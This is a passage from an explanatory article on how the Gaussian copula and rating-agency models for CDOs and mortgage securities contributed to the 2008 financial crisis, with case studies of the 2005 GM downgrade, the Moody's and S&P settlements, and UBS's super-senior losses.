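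Assuming a common factor also made the calculations much faster. Without it, banks had to simulate hundreds of thousands of scenarios. One bank needed more than forty hours to calculate its hedges this way, according to MacKenzie and Spears. With the common factor, a computer could treat defaults as independent for each value of *M* and then average over the values, which was fast enough for daily use.

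### Why extreme losses look unrelated

Critics of the Gaussian copula often point to its lack of tail dependence. Suppose company A has an exceptionally bad result. Tail dependence means that the chance of company B doing equally badly stays above zero however extreme the result is. If A's score is exactly *t* standard deviations below the mean, the Gaussian copula puts the chance that B's is at least as low at

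N(−*t* √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))).

For any correlation below 1, this shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. The table shows it for a correlation of 0.5, alongside the corresponding values for a copula based on Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the fat-tailed distribution used in the previous section.

| How bad A's result is | Chance B does at least as badly: Gaussian | Student's *t* |
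|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 16% |

In the Gaussian model, the more severe a disaster at one company, the more likely it is to result from that company's own bad luck. In a financial crisis the opposite is more plausible, because the worst outcomes come from causes that affect everyone.

The *t* copula was available before the crisis. Analysts at Lehman Brothers promoted it for a couple of years, but Li recalled that users found little difference when they used it to value CDO tranches. He also cited later work in which it matched market prices less well than the Gaussian. Part of the reason may be that the two copulas give similar chances of a joint default for companies with a default probability of 5 percent (first row of the table), and differ substantially only for much rarer events.

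### Implied and base correlation

Analysts in the late 1990s commonly used the correlation between companies' share prices in place of the one they needed, with little theory to justify it. In 2003 and 2004 the investment banks created standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, such as 125 North American companies with investment-grade ratings. Anyone could then see the market price of protection against a given part of the pool's losses, such as the part between 3 and 6 percent. Traders solved the copula for the value of ρ that reproduced this price, and called it the implied correlation.

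The method was mathematically flawed because one tranche price could correspond to two correlations, and a price that was too high corresponded to none. In a large pool with a default probability of 2 percent and no recoveries, a tranche that bears losses between 3 and 6 percent loses nothing at zero correlation, because the pool loses exactly 2 percent. The tranche's expected loss is about 5 percent at a correlation of 0.05 and 12 percent at 0.20, but falls back to just over 5 percent at 0.90, because at that correlation the pool usually has almost no defaults.

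A team at J.P. Morgan used base correlation to avoid getting two correlations from one price. The method uses tranches that all start at zero, rather than tranches such as 3 to 6 percent. The market already traded the 0 to 3 percent tranche. The others, such as 0 to 6 and 0 to 9 percent, were hypothetical, and the team calculated their prices from those of the traded tranches. The expected loss on a tranche that starts at zero always falls as correlation rises, so each price corresponds to at most one correlation.

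MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, explain that traders always needed a higher correlation to match the price of the most senior tranche than for the middle ones, a pattern known as the correlation skew. If the model were right, every tranche of a pool would give the same correlation, since all of them depend on the same companies. One reason for the skew may have been the overhead of doing a deal, which had little to do with defaults. An interviewee said that the model might justify a yearly premium of only 0.03 percent for super-senior protection, but nobody would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.10 percent. Because of the skew, a bank could match every market price only by using several correlations where the model assumed one, so matching prices was no evidence that the model could predict losses.

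### The downgrade of General Motors

In May 2005 many hedge funds lost money on a trade that depended on this model. *Slices of Risk*, a front-page Wall Street Journal story (Whitehouse, 2005), described the trade with representative figures. An investor agreed to cover the first $10 million of default losses on a pool of companies for $3.5 million upfront and $500,000 a year. To offset the risk, the investor bought protection on $20 million of a safer tranche for $415,000 a year. The two-to-one ratio came from the model. If the market came to see all the companies as riskier, the gain on the larger hedge would make up for the loss on the riskier tranche.

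Banks were eager to take the other side because they had bought protection on middle tranches from their clients and wanted to pass some of it on. Riskier tranches offered high income to compensate for their risk. Gibson (2004) found in *Understanding the Risk of Synthetic CDOs* that the junior tranches are usually a small part of a pool but bear most of its credit risk.

On 5 May, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade, while the outlook for most other companies stayed about the same. In the one-factor model, this was a shock to *Z* for two companies, and the hedge protected only against changes common to all companies. In an index of 125 equally weighted companies, one default would cost the pool 0.48 percent if creditors recovered 40 percent of their money, the usual assumption. Two defaults would wipe out almost a third of a tranche covering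 the first 3 percent of losses and leave every tranche above it intact.

Within two weeks, the upfront price of protection on the riskiest tranche rose from $3.5 million to about $6.5 million, a paper loss of nearly $3 million for the investor. Whitehouse reported that the price of protection on the middle tranche rose too little to help. According to MacKenzie and Spears, it fell, so the hedge lost money too. Their interviewees blamed a large hedge fund that decided to exit the trade. It had to buy protection on the riskiest tranche and sell it on the middle one, which moved both prices against everyone with the same positions and pushed others to exit too. GLG Credit Fund lost about 14.5 percent that month, and its manager told investors that the market's reaction had been too improbable for the fund's risk model to capture.

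On some days, no correlation value could make the standard models match market prices. Li told a trader in London to make the same trade that had just failed, selling protection on the riskiest tranche and buying it on the middle one. The trader made more than $10 million within days, which suggests that forced trading had pushed prices well beyond what the risk of default justified.

It is hard to establish how far the hedge funds had trusted the model. One banker said at the time that people had considered the models almost infallible. A market participant interviewed by MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 disagreed, saying no one was stupid enough to think such a hedge would hold if anything else changed. Both may be right about different investors. Whitehouse pointed out that users could have changed the assumption that all the companies' risks would move together, and that some had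 ignored this option, knowingly or not.

### What the modellers knew and why they kept the formula

The January 2007 interview was one of 29 that MacKenzie and Spears's project conducted before the crisis. Eight were with quants, the people who build and run banks' models, and five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. The sample is small, but hindsight about 2008 could not have influenced the answers. Only the youngest came close to defending the formula, and even he said it gave too little weight to extreme events. The other four were critical, although three had helped to develop it. One called it "fundamentally flawed" and agreed with those who considered it an elaborate way of filling in missing prices.

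Their deeper objection came from comparing the Gaussian copula with Black–Scholes, the standard model for pricing options. Black–Scholes gives the cost of a portfolio of shares and safe bonds that reproduces the option's payoff. If the option trades at a different price, a trader can in principle buy the cheaper of the two and sell the more expensive one for a riskless profit. The Gaussian copula provided no such portfolio, so when market prices differed from its results, traders saw a defect in the model rather than a chance to profit. It predicted prices well mainly because everyone used it with roughly the same inputs.

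Banks kept the formula partly because it made negotiation easier. Two traders could agree on a correlation overnight and work out the price from the next morning's market. But different programs for the same model might give premiums of 0.99 and 1.01 percent for the same correlation, a large enough difference to spoil a deal. Traders in the standard tranches stopped quoting correlations, though those negotiating more complex deals still did.

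Pay was a stronger reason. Most credit derivatives ran for five to ten years, and traders wanted the bank to book the whole expected profit on the first day so that it would raise that year's bonus. The energy company Enron had booked profits this way without restraint, and after it went bankrupt in 2001, auditors became stricter and wanted observable inputs and proof that the trade was hedged. In practice, they treated a correlation as observed if it was calculated from market prices with the standard model, and the bank's risk controllers used the same model to judge the hedge. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that a model's most important role in investment banking was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

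Bankers who knew the Gaussian copula's faults had good reasons of their own to keep using it. A bank that adopted a better model might have lost money for years. Its hedges would have been right in the long run, but daily prices would have continued to follow the Gaussian copula, making the position look badly hedged. A monthly survey called Totem also let each bank's accountants compare its valuations with those of its competitors. J.P. Morgan invented base correlation but adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else had.

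Banks kept using the formula after the crisis as well. In 2008, fear of a general collapse made super-senior protection so expensive that often no correlation in the model could reproduce its price. This was because banks had assumed that creditors always recover 40 percent after a default, which limits a pool's loss to 60 percent even if every company fails. Banks then changed the model so that recoveries fall in a bad economy. Li said in 2018 that the Gaussian copula was still the standard for trading pools of corporate credit.

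### Corporate debt and mortgages

Salmon claimed that Li's formula let banks turn almost anything into AAA bonds, and that they used it to price hundreds of billions of dollars of CDOs filled with mortgages. However, the people who used the most developed version of the formula dealt mainly in corporate debt. According to one interviewee, their losses at a bank were about a billion dollars, which was painful but survivable. MacKenzie and Spears cite far larger losses on ABS CDOs, which were made from mortgage securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

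At most banks, ABS CDOs belonged to the mortgage desks, not the derivatives departments. Some of these desks projected the cash flows of the underlying securities, using their own judgment about mortgage defaults. Others took default probabilities from the securities' credit ratings and fed them into a Gaussian copula. Many participants did neither and only checked that a deal would get the ratings they wanted. A senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when he asked which correlation model the firm had used.

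The formula reached the mortgage market mainly through the rating agencies, which applied simpler versions of it to ABS CDOs, with correlations set largely by judgment. MacKenzie and Spears therefore argue that the formula contributed to the crisis but did not cause it by itself. They give more weight to the agencies' estimates of default probability, which were based on years of rising house prices, and to the agencies' decision to treat mortgage securities much like companies. Bankers knew the agencies' methods and exploited them. Two interviewees had used optimisation software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche, and high yields usually mean that investors see high risk.

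Salmon was also wrong about where Li's correlations came from. He wrote that Li took them from the prices of credit default swaps, which had existed for less than a decade, a period when house prices were soaring. Li used market prices, such as those of bonds, to find each company's chance of default, and on his desk he estimated correlations from share prices. Salmon was right that a short and favourable history had made the risk look small, but in the mortgage market that history affected the default probabilities directly. He was also right that experts had warned of misuse. In 2005 Li told Whitehouse that very few people understood the essence of the model, and the Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie said he thought the market had extended it beyond its appropriate use.

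Li's defence goes too far in the other direction. He told Puccetti and Scherer that from a modelling perspective the Gaussian copula had "nothing to do with the subprime crisis". A company can only default or survive, whereas a homeowner can also repay early, and a mortgage security may contain thousands of loans whose performance depends on interest rates and house prices. These are good reasons not to use the formula for mortgages, but people may still have used it. In the same interview, Li criticised the rating agencies for using a version of the copula that substantially underestimated correlation in another type of investment vehicle.

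By his own account, Li put together a small team a few years before the crisis to model subprime loans without a copula, using borrowers' credit scores, interest rates and house prices. The team soon found that new loans were defaulting at three to five times the rate of earlier ones, and sometimes six or seven times. If that continued, the bonds in the main subprime index were worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar, while the market still priced them at close to 100. Only a small group knew this, and Li remarked that having the best modellers did not guarantee that their message would reach the top of a firm.

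He doubts that a different copula would have prevented the crisis. Under the one-factor formula, a better correlation estimate alone could have done little. If an analyst puts the default probability at 5 percent, the chance of losing more than a fifth of the pool is at most 8 percent, whatever the correlation ρ. If the true default probability is 15 percent, that chance is 17 percent even at a correlation of 0.05.

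## How rating agencies modelled mortgage securities and CDOs

Analysts who valued mortgage CDOs often took default probabilities from credit ratings, so any error in the ratings carried over into their calculations. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) first rated the RMBS based on the home loans, then used those ratings to assess the CDOs that bought the RMBS. Both stages relied heavily on models, but analysts and managers chose many of the inputs and often departed from the results.

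### From home loans to a rating

Moody's started with the characteristics of the loans in a pool, such as the size of each loan relative to the value of the house and the borrower's credit score. From these its analysts estimated the pool's expected loss, meaning the average over all possible outcomes. They then assumed that the possible losses followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The loss itself can't be negative and has a long tail of high values. If the expected loss is *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is *s*, the chance that the pool loses more than *x* is

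P(*L* > *x*) = N((ln(*m*/*x*) − *s*²/2) / *s*).

Suppose *m* is 4 percent, *s* is 0.6, and the AAA tranche loses money only if the pool loses more than 20 percent. The expression in the outer brackets is then −2.98, which gives the tranche a 0.14 percent probability of losing money, or one in 700. If the expected loss is really 8 percent, the probability is 3.4 percent, or one in 30.

Moody's graded each tranche by the loss expected on that tranche. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, an account of the company's conduct that accompanied a 2017 settlement, quotes the method Moody's published in 1996. Analysts multiplied each possible loss on the tranche by its probability, added up the results and divided by the size of the tranche. In the example, this gives about 0.007 percent for the AAA tranche. Analysts then compared the effect on the investor's yield with a schedule for corporate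 bonds, so that a grade would mean the same for a tranche as for a corporate bond.

From 2001, however, Moody's analysts no longer did this calculation for RMBS tranches below AAA. Instead, they used "tranching tools", which took the pool's expected loss and the cushion required for AAA and calculated the cushions for the grades in between by simple arithmetic. Moody's had designed the tools to reproduce the ratings from its earlier model. The tools always set the cushion for a B2 rating, which is well below investment grade, equal to the pool's expected loss. An internal memorandum of January 2007 acknowledged that this was wrong, because B2 required protection against worse-than-average losses, and advised staff to avoid the topic because it was sensitive. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check had found ratings "4 notches off", a notch being one step on the rating scale.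 If the error always made ratings too high, a bond rated in the middle of the BBB range, the kind that mezzanine CDOs bought, belonged at the bottom of the BB range.

### Judgment in the M3 model

Moody's also developed a more elaborate model, Moody's Mortgage Metrics, or M3. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), M3 drew on data from more than 500,000 loans and estimated a pool's losses in 1,250 economic scenarios. Across those scenarios, house prices rose by an average of about 4 percent a year. Moody's used M3 for subprime loans only from late 2006, after house prices had peaked, so it had rated most of the boom's subprime securities with older tools.

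A AAA rating depends on the worst scenarios, so a rising average doesn't by itself make the rating too generous. Roger Stein, who led the group that built the subprime version of the model, described Moody's method in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*. The model took the worst loss from the 1,250 scenarios and multiplied it by a factor greater than two. If the worst loss was 10 percent and the factor was 2.2, the starting point for the AAA tranche would be protection against a loss of 22 percent. Analysts could then adjust this figure for features of a particular deal.

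Moody's chose the factor by judgment. Its mortgage specialists looked at representative pools and decided what losses seemed appropriate, and Stein's team changed the model until its results agreed. Historical data alone had produced losses that the specialists considered too low, even on average. Borrowers who sell or refinance pay off their loans and can no longer default on them, and this happens often when house prices are rising. In one important correction, the team lowered both the normal rate of early repayment and how much it rose with house prices, so that more of the risky borrowers remained in the pool. The team also treated certain types of loans and paperwork as riskier than they had been in the past.

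The Commission's interviewer asked why Moody's needed a model if experts determined the result. Stein replied that historical data was a good guide to how repayments, defaults and losses were related, but not to their level. A shared model also let analysts rank deals consistently and showed investors what affected a rating. This defence is reasonable, and it means human judgment made M3 more cautious, but the adjusted losses still proved far too low for many securities. Stein said that Moody's had since repeated the exercise with data from the crisis, and that historical data alone still couldn't produce large enough losses in the tail.

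Lenders' incentives had also changed since the older loans were made, a problem that a longer record of house prices would not have solved. Lenders had often kept the older loans, so they had a reason to learn things that no database recorded, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, by Rajan, Seru and Vig, argues that lenders who sold their loans stopped collecting this "soft" information and relied on "hard" information such as credit scores. Default models fitted to the earlier loans then underestimated defaults on the later ones, especially among borrowers for whom soft information mattered most.

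Suppose half the applicants with a certain credit score have a 4 percent chance of default and half have a 12 percent chance, and only a careful loan officer can tell them apart. A lender that keeps its loans accepts only the safer applicants, so the data show a 4 percent default rate for people with this score. When the lender begins to sell its loans, it accepts everyone, and the default rate rises to 8 percent. The data available to a rating agency do not change, because the new borrowers have the same credit score as the old ones.

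### Rating a pool of rated bonds

Moody's rated a CDO using the ratings of the RMBS in its pool, without re-examining the underlying home loans. Its analysts used each security's rating to look up a default probability in a standard table compiled from the past performance of Moody's ratings. For a BBB bond, the probability was about 5 percent. They then needed to estimate how many of the bonds would default together.

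Witt (2010), in *Statement of Gary Witt*, described the method to the Commission. He joined Moody's CDO group in 2000 and was one of its managing directors in 2004 and 2005. Until 2005 the group used the binomial expansion technique, which replaces a large number of correlated bonds with a smaller number of independent ones. Analysts called this smaller number the diversity score. For *n* similar bonds with default correlation ρ, the score that gives the same variance of losses is

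*D* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.14, a pool of 100 bonds counts as about seven independent bonds, and adding thousands more would not change this much.

Witt described a CDO that owns $100 million of BBB bonds and issues a $70 million senior tranche. If the pool has a diversity score of 10, the analyst treats it as ten independent bonds of $10 million each. The senior tranche loses money if four or more of them default with nothing recovered. The probability of that is about one in 1,000, which would earn the tranche a rating of about AA. With a diversity score of 20, the tranche loses money only if seven or more of twenty bonds default, and the probability falls to about one in 30,000, clearly good enough for AAA. With a score of seven, the probability would be about one in 270.

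Witt called the correlations behind the scores educated guesses. Moody's wrote in 2000 that very few structured securities had ever defaulted, so it had based its assumptions on "a priori views" of how closely different types of asset were related. Moody's assumed a default correlation of 14 percent between two bonds backed by the same type of loan, 3 percent between prime and lower-quality residential mortgages, and zero between mortgages and aircraft leases.

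These assumptions mattered more as CDO managers concentrated on mortgages. The average diversity score of the mezzanine CDOs that Moody's rated fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004, and Witt began to worry that a method based on independent bonds was no longer suitable. He worked weekends and late nights to develop a version that included correlation directly, which Moody's published but did not adopt for CDOs of this kind. His group had no research staff of its own, and the number of deals was growing by half each year. When he tried to hire an experienced analyst, his superior refused to pay an extra $20,000, and an insurance company hired the candidate instead.

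In June 2005 Moody's adopted the Gaussian copula for ABS CDOs, with new correlations. Witt had reservations about the formula's thin tails but considered it an improvement on assuming defaults were independent. The new correlations partly offset that improvement. For two subprime securities issued a year apart, Moody's used a copula correlation of 27 percent. At a default probability of 5 percent, this corresponds to a default correlation of about 8 percent, compared with 14 percent previously. In Moody's own tests on two CDOs of RMBS, reported by the Justice Department, the new models and correlations produced lower expected losses than the old ones, so a CDO needed less protection to get the same rating.

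Witt defended the change as the result of studying more data more systematically. He said that in hindsight the correlations should have been higher, but that raising them much would have been hard to justify at the time. Defaults had been few, and for two years investors had been demanding less and less extra interest to hold AAA tranches of mezzanine CDOs. Both facts came from the same calm period, so neither was independent evidence that CDOs were safe.

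### Default probability at Standard & Poor's

S&P rated a tranche by its probability of default, whereas Moody's officially used expected loss. If a thin tranche and a thick one each have a 1 percent chance of taking a loss, S&P's method gives them the same grade. If the loss would wipe out the thin tranche but cost holders of the thick one only a tenth of their money, the expected losses are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and Moody's method gives the thin tranche a lower grade. Since Moody's tranching tools didn't calculate expected losses below AAA, the two agencies' methods differed less for RMBS than Moody's publications suggested.

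For CDOs, S&P's analysts used a Gaussian copula to simulate the distribution of losses on the pool. They set a maximum default probability for each grade and found the loss that the pool would exceed with that probability. A tranche earned the grade if it would still pay in full at that loss. For example, in a large pool with default probabilities of 5 percent, a copula correlation of 0.20 and no recoveries, losses exceed 38 percent of the pool one time in 1,000. If the maximum default probability for AAA is one in 1,000, the AAA tranche can be no larger than 62 percent of the CDO.

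Despite these differences, both agencies used ratings as inputs to the CDO calculation. Any mistake that affected all RMBS ratings in the same way therefore affected every bond in a CDO's pool.

### A small error in two stages

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) uses CDOs to show that creating tranches amplifies errors in the estimated risk of the underlying securities. It concludes that most structured securities could have received high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default probabilities and correlations.

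The table applies this idea to both stages of a mortgage deal, using the lognormal formula for the loan pools and Witt's method for the CDO. An agency expects each pool to lose 4 percent, again with *s* at 0.6. The AAA tranche of each RMBS loses money if pool losses exceed 20 percent. The BBB tranche defaults if they exceed 9 percent, and the agency estimates a 5 percent chance of that. The CDO owns BBB tranches equivalent to twenty independent bonds, and its senior tranche makes up 70 percent of the deal. In this example, the agency's only error is its estimate of the expected loss on the loans.

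| True expected loss on the loans | Chance of loss: AAA tranche of the RMBS | Chance of default: BBB tranche of the RMBS | Chance of loss: senior tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (the agency's estimate) | 0.14% | 5% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.45% | 10% | 0.24% |
| 6% | 1.1% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 8% | 3.4% | 31% | 43% |
| 10% | 7% | 45% | 87% |

If the loans lose 5 percent on average instead of 4, the risk to the RMBS's AAA tranche roughly triples. The risk to the CDO's senior tranche rises more than seventyfold, although it was the safer of the two by the agency's figures. It rises so sharply because, in the binomial calculation, the chance of seven simultaneous defaults grows much faster than the chance of one. Beyond an expected loss of about 8 percent, the CDO's senior tranche is riskier than the BBB bonds that back it.

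According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, of the securities issued in 2006 that Moody's had rated AAA, it later downgraded about 80 percent of RMBS tranches and more than 90 percent of CDO securities. Just under 10 percent of the RMBS tranches became impaired, meaning roughly that investors had not received payments they were owed or faced severe losses, compared with about 80 percent of the CDO securities. Moody's had underestimated the risk of both, so it downgraded them at similar rates. Far more of the CDO securities became impaired because the CDOs owned the lower RMBS tranches that protected most AAA RMBS investors from losses.

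The CDOs' concentration in housing debt also helps to explain their impairments. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined the assets of 534 ABS CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 that the bond insurers MBIA or Ambac had covered. On average, RMBS and securities backed by home equity loans made up 70 percent of the assets, and CDO tranches backed by housing made up another 19 percent. About three quarters of the CDOs' assets were mortgages from 2005 and 2006. These bonds could hardly default independently of one another if house prices fell across the country, so the CDOs suffered from errors in the estimates of both default probability and correlation.

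Benmelech and Dlugosz concluded, on evidence they described as anecdotal, that one of the main reasons the ratings collapsed was overreliance on statistical models that ignored nationwide causes of default. Because CDOs were so alike, the same mistake affected many of them. The average downgrade of a structured security was 2.5 notches in 2006 and 5.6 notches in the first nine months of 2008. By early 2009, ABS CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion that banks, insurers and asset managers worldwide had written off in the crisis.

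### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) considers another possible cause of the errors besides the models and their inputs: what analysts did after a model had produced its result. It uses one agency's records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The records include the share of each deal that the agency's model would have allowed to be rated AAA, which can be compared with the share that actually received that rating.

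To check that the rating agency's model was standard, researchers ran a simple Gaussian copula simulation using the agency's figures for credit quality, correlation and maturity. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model. The actual AAA shares had a correlation of only 0.49 with the shares calculated by the agency's model. In 84 percent of the deals, the AAA tranche was larger than the model's result, and the excess averaged 12.1 percent of the deal.

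The agency made the largest adjustments to deals for which its model produced the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth of deals, the modelled AAA share averaged 42.6 percent, but the agency rated an average of 69.4 percent AAA. In the highest fifth, the average adjustment was close to zero, and an average of 85.3 percent was rated AAA. The adjustments therefore made deals with very different risks look more alike.

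Griffin and Tang tested whether analysts had good reasons for overruling the model, including a manager's experience, insurance or extra collateral that the model left out. None of the reasons they tested accounted for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009. If the analysts had been adding useful information, those CDOs should have done no worse than others. Some of the difference may have arisen because these deals were already risky by the model's estimate, but in that case the analysts had overruled a correct estimate.

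The agency was also lenient with its own AAA standard. Before April 2007, only 1.4 percent of AAA tranches met the default probability it had published for that grade, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. This leniency enlarged the average AAA tranche by a further 2.7 percent of the deal. Around 1 April 2007, the agency began applying the published standard to most new CDOs. Griffin and Tang estimated that without either practice the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, a difference in market value of $86 billion across the 916 deals.

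Overruling the model made the ratings less accurate, but following it would not necessarily have protected investors, because the model also underestimated how bad losses could be. In a CDO with the average figures for the most heavily adjusted group, if the assets lose 40 percent, the actual AAA tranche loses about 14 percent of its principal, while a tranche of the size the model allowed loses nothing. If the assets lose 75 percent, as in an earlier example, the actual tranche loses 64 percent and the smaller one loses 41 percent.

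The agencies argued that they had made an honest mistake which almost everyone shared. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told the House of Representatives in October 2008, before Griffin and Tang's study appeared, that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. He also said there was no evidence of misconduct by S&P's analysts, and that the US securities regulator, the SEC, had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers.

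Griffin and Tang accepted that direct evidence of wrongdoing was thin, limited mainly to a few embarrassing emails among more than two million the SEC had examined. In the best known, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The SEC's head of examinations did say that staff had found shortcomings in the rating processes of all three firms they examined, Fitch, Moody's and S&P. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that analysts at Moody's and S&P had known about riskier loans and weaker lending standards in the years before the crisis. Analysts could know that loans were getting worse without predicting a national collapse in house prices, so Sharma may have been right about the collapse even though his analysts had reasons to demand larger cushions.

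### Competition between agencies

One theory of why an agency would make a rating more generous than its model is rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and uses only the most favourable. Ratings can then be too high on average even if every agency is honest. Another theory is rating catering, in which an agency relaxes its own standards to avoid losing the business.

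Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested both theories and identified the agency in the earlier study as S&P. They had detailed assumptions from both S&P and Moody's for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30 percent on average and their default correlations by 57 percent. When run through a common model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5 percent. Yet in a larger set of 2,790 CDOs, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96 percent by value were rated AAA by both.

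Although the agencies used different assumptions, they reached the same ratings by adjusting their results towards each other's. When Moody's assumptions allowed an AAA tranche 10 percent larger than S&P's, S&P added about 7 percent to the size its own model produced. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5 percent. S&P didn't discuss its assumptions with Moody's directly, but the banker arranging the deal could tell each agency what the other had offered. After the crisis began, the agency that had initially considered a pool riskier downgraded the CDO further, which suggests that its first assessment was the more honest one.

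In this sample, tranches rated AAA by both agencies did worse than those with only one rating. That is better evidence for catering than for shopping, because tranches with two AAA ratings should have done better if issuers had simply picked the most generous agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite across structured securities in general, where tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, particularly if that rating came from S&P. Griffin and colleagues pointed out that some of this earlier work used data from before many of the downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves doubted that shopping could explain the whole collapse, since two or three agencies had rated more than 80 percent of the tranches.

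Former Moody's employees described similar pressure. Eric Kolchinsky, a former head of its US ABS CDO business, told the Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker had then obtained two AAA ratings by going to another agency. Witt recalled that S&P was slow to update its interest-rate assumptions as rates rose in 2004 and 2005. S&P's ratings of lower RMBS tranches therefore stayed higher than Moody's, and Moody's lost business until S&P changed the assumptions in mid-2005.

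Witt also described a case in which Moody's resisted the pressure. At the start of the crisis, its group for commercial mortgage securities adopted stricter standards, and by his recollection its market share fell from 75 to 25 percent. He said he had been told to get ratings right first and maximise profits second, and that he was allowed to lose a deal if he could explain why the other agency was wrong. The commercial mortgage group could point to trouble that had already started, but an analyst in 2005 who expected house prices to fall would have had only a forecast, which would have made losing that much business much harder to justify.

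### The settlements with S&P and Moody's

The US Justice Department and a number of states took legal action over the ratings. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Neither company admitted breaking the law, but each accepted a statement of facts about how it had produced its ratings.

Moody's statement describes how the agency loosened its AAA standard for CDOs. In March 2004 a memorandum to executives warned that Moody's might be unable to compete in synthetic CDOs with its existing standard. The following month a committee allowed analysts to use, as the AAA limit, the geometric mean of the expected-loss limits for AAA and the next grade down. If the lower grade's limit is ten times the original AAA limit, the new limit is √10, or about 3.2, times the original. The committee decided not to announce the change. By 2005 analysts were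 applying the looser limit to ordinary CDOs as well. Many of the bankers who arranged deals knew about it, but investors who relied on the published table did not.

The committee's minutes also record a technical argument that the AAA limit was far stricter, relative to companies' historical defaults, than the limit for any other grade. That may have been true of corporate bonds, but it did not show that the limit was too strict for CDOs, whose losses Moody's had little experience of. If the argument was sound, Moody's could have published it along with the new limit.

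Emails about correlations show the same concern with competitors. In March 2004 an analyst told senior managers that certain banks would stop bringing synthetic deals to Moody's unless it accepted loss cushions comparable to S&P's. In February 2005 Moody's CDO managers noted that new correlations for asset-backed securities had "made us more competitive", although Moody's still required larger cushions than S&P. The timing doesn't prove that Moody's chose the correlations to become more competitive, and its tests on a CDO made from other CDOs had shown higher expected losses with the new approach.

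By the spring of 2007 the looser standard had become a problem for Moody's itself, because some of the new CDOs it was rating owned AAA tranches of older CDOs that its analysts had assessed with the geometric mean. In May the analysts began to assume a higher default probability for AAA tranches in such pools, because they knew the tranches did not meet the published limit. Moody's stopped using the geometric mean for new ratings in November 2008. When it removed the looser limit from its public software in 2010, it told users that AAA results had become about half a notch more conservative. A half-notch difference can explain very little of the losses on CDOs.

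## How UBS came to hold $50 billion of securities its risk reports left out

In mid-2007 the Swiss bank UBS held about $50 billion of AAA-rated super-senior CDO tranches, and its senior managers did not know how much it could lose on them. By mid-2008 the bank had written down its mortgage and related securities by about $42.8 billion. Super-senior tranches made up $21.7 billion of this, more than any other type of holding. These figures come from *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of an investigation by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which then supervised Swiss banks. The bank's leaders learned the scale of the problem on 6 August 2007, according to UBS (2010). Just over a year later the Swiss state had to rescue UBS with 6 billion francs of capital and a central bank fund that acquired $39.6 billion of its securities.

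The regulator first made UBS investigate itself. The bank published a summary for its shareholders in April 2008, and the regulator's report in September confirmed its conclusions. The two reports aren't fully independent. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal audit department prepared UBS's account with outside lawyers and accountants. Internal audit had failed to warn about subprime securities in its reviews of the investment bank, and the regulator had missed the danger too. Both had some reason to blame faulty systems rather than individuals.

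### A trade that had to be large

UBS's CDO desk packaged mortgage securities into CDOs and sold tranches of them to investors. The super-senior tranches paid so little interest that buyers were hard to find, so the desk kept them. It also bought super-senior tranches from others. In *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, Salmon quoted the shareholder report's figure of $20.8 billion for these purchases, which leaves about $29 billion of the $50 billion from UBS's own deals.

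The desk ran a carry trade, borrowing cheaply to buy securities that paid slightly more and keeping the difference. The margin was thin, so only a very large position could earn a worthwhile amount. For example, if a tranche paid 0.2 percentage points more than it cost to fund and hedge, $1 billion would earn $2 million a year. A $50 billion position would earn $100 million a year, and at that rate UBS would have needed 217 years to earn back $21.7 billion.

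### From a AAA rating to a VaR near zero

A tranche that rarely trades has no useful price history for a VaR model, so analysts have to use the history of securities they consider similar. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS's staff gave too much weight to the AAA rating when they assessed super-senior tranches, and that the bank's risk measures reflected this. Risk magazine's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* also described the bank's VaR and stress tests as based on data from five years of "relatively positive growth".

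If the borrowed prices had a daily volatility of 0.01 percent, the one-day VaR of an unhedged $50 billion position would be less than $12 million, and the Basel formula would require about $110 million of capital. UBS wrote down almost 200 times that amount. The bank's actual inputs may have differed, but the result was similar. Staff regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so key internal reports left them out, and regulators required very little capital against them.

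The error was in the choice of data, so the formula could not have corrected it. The rating agencies used the same letter grades for CDO tranches and corporate bonds, but UBS's own staff treated the two as equivalent.

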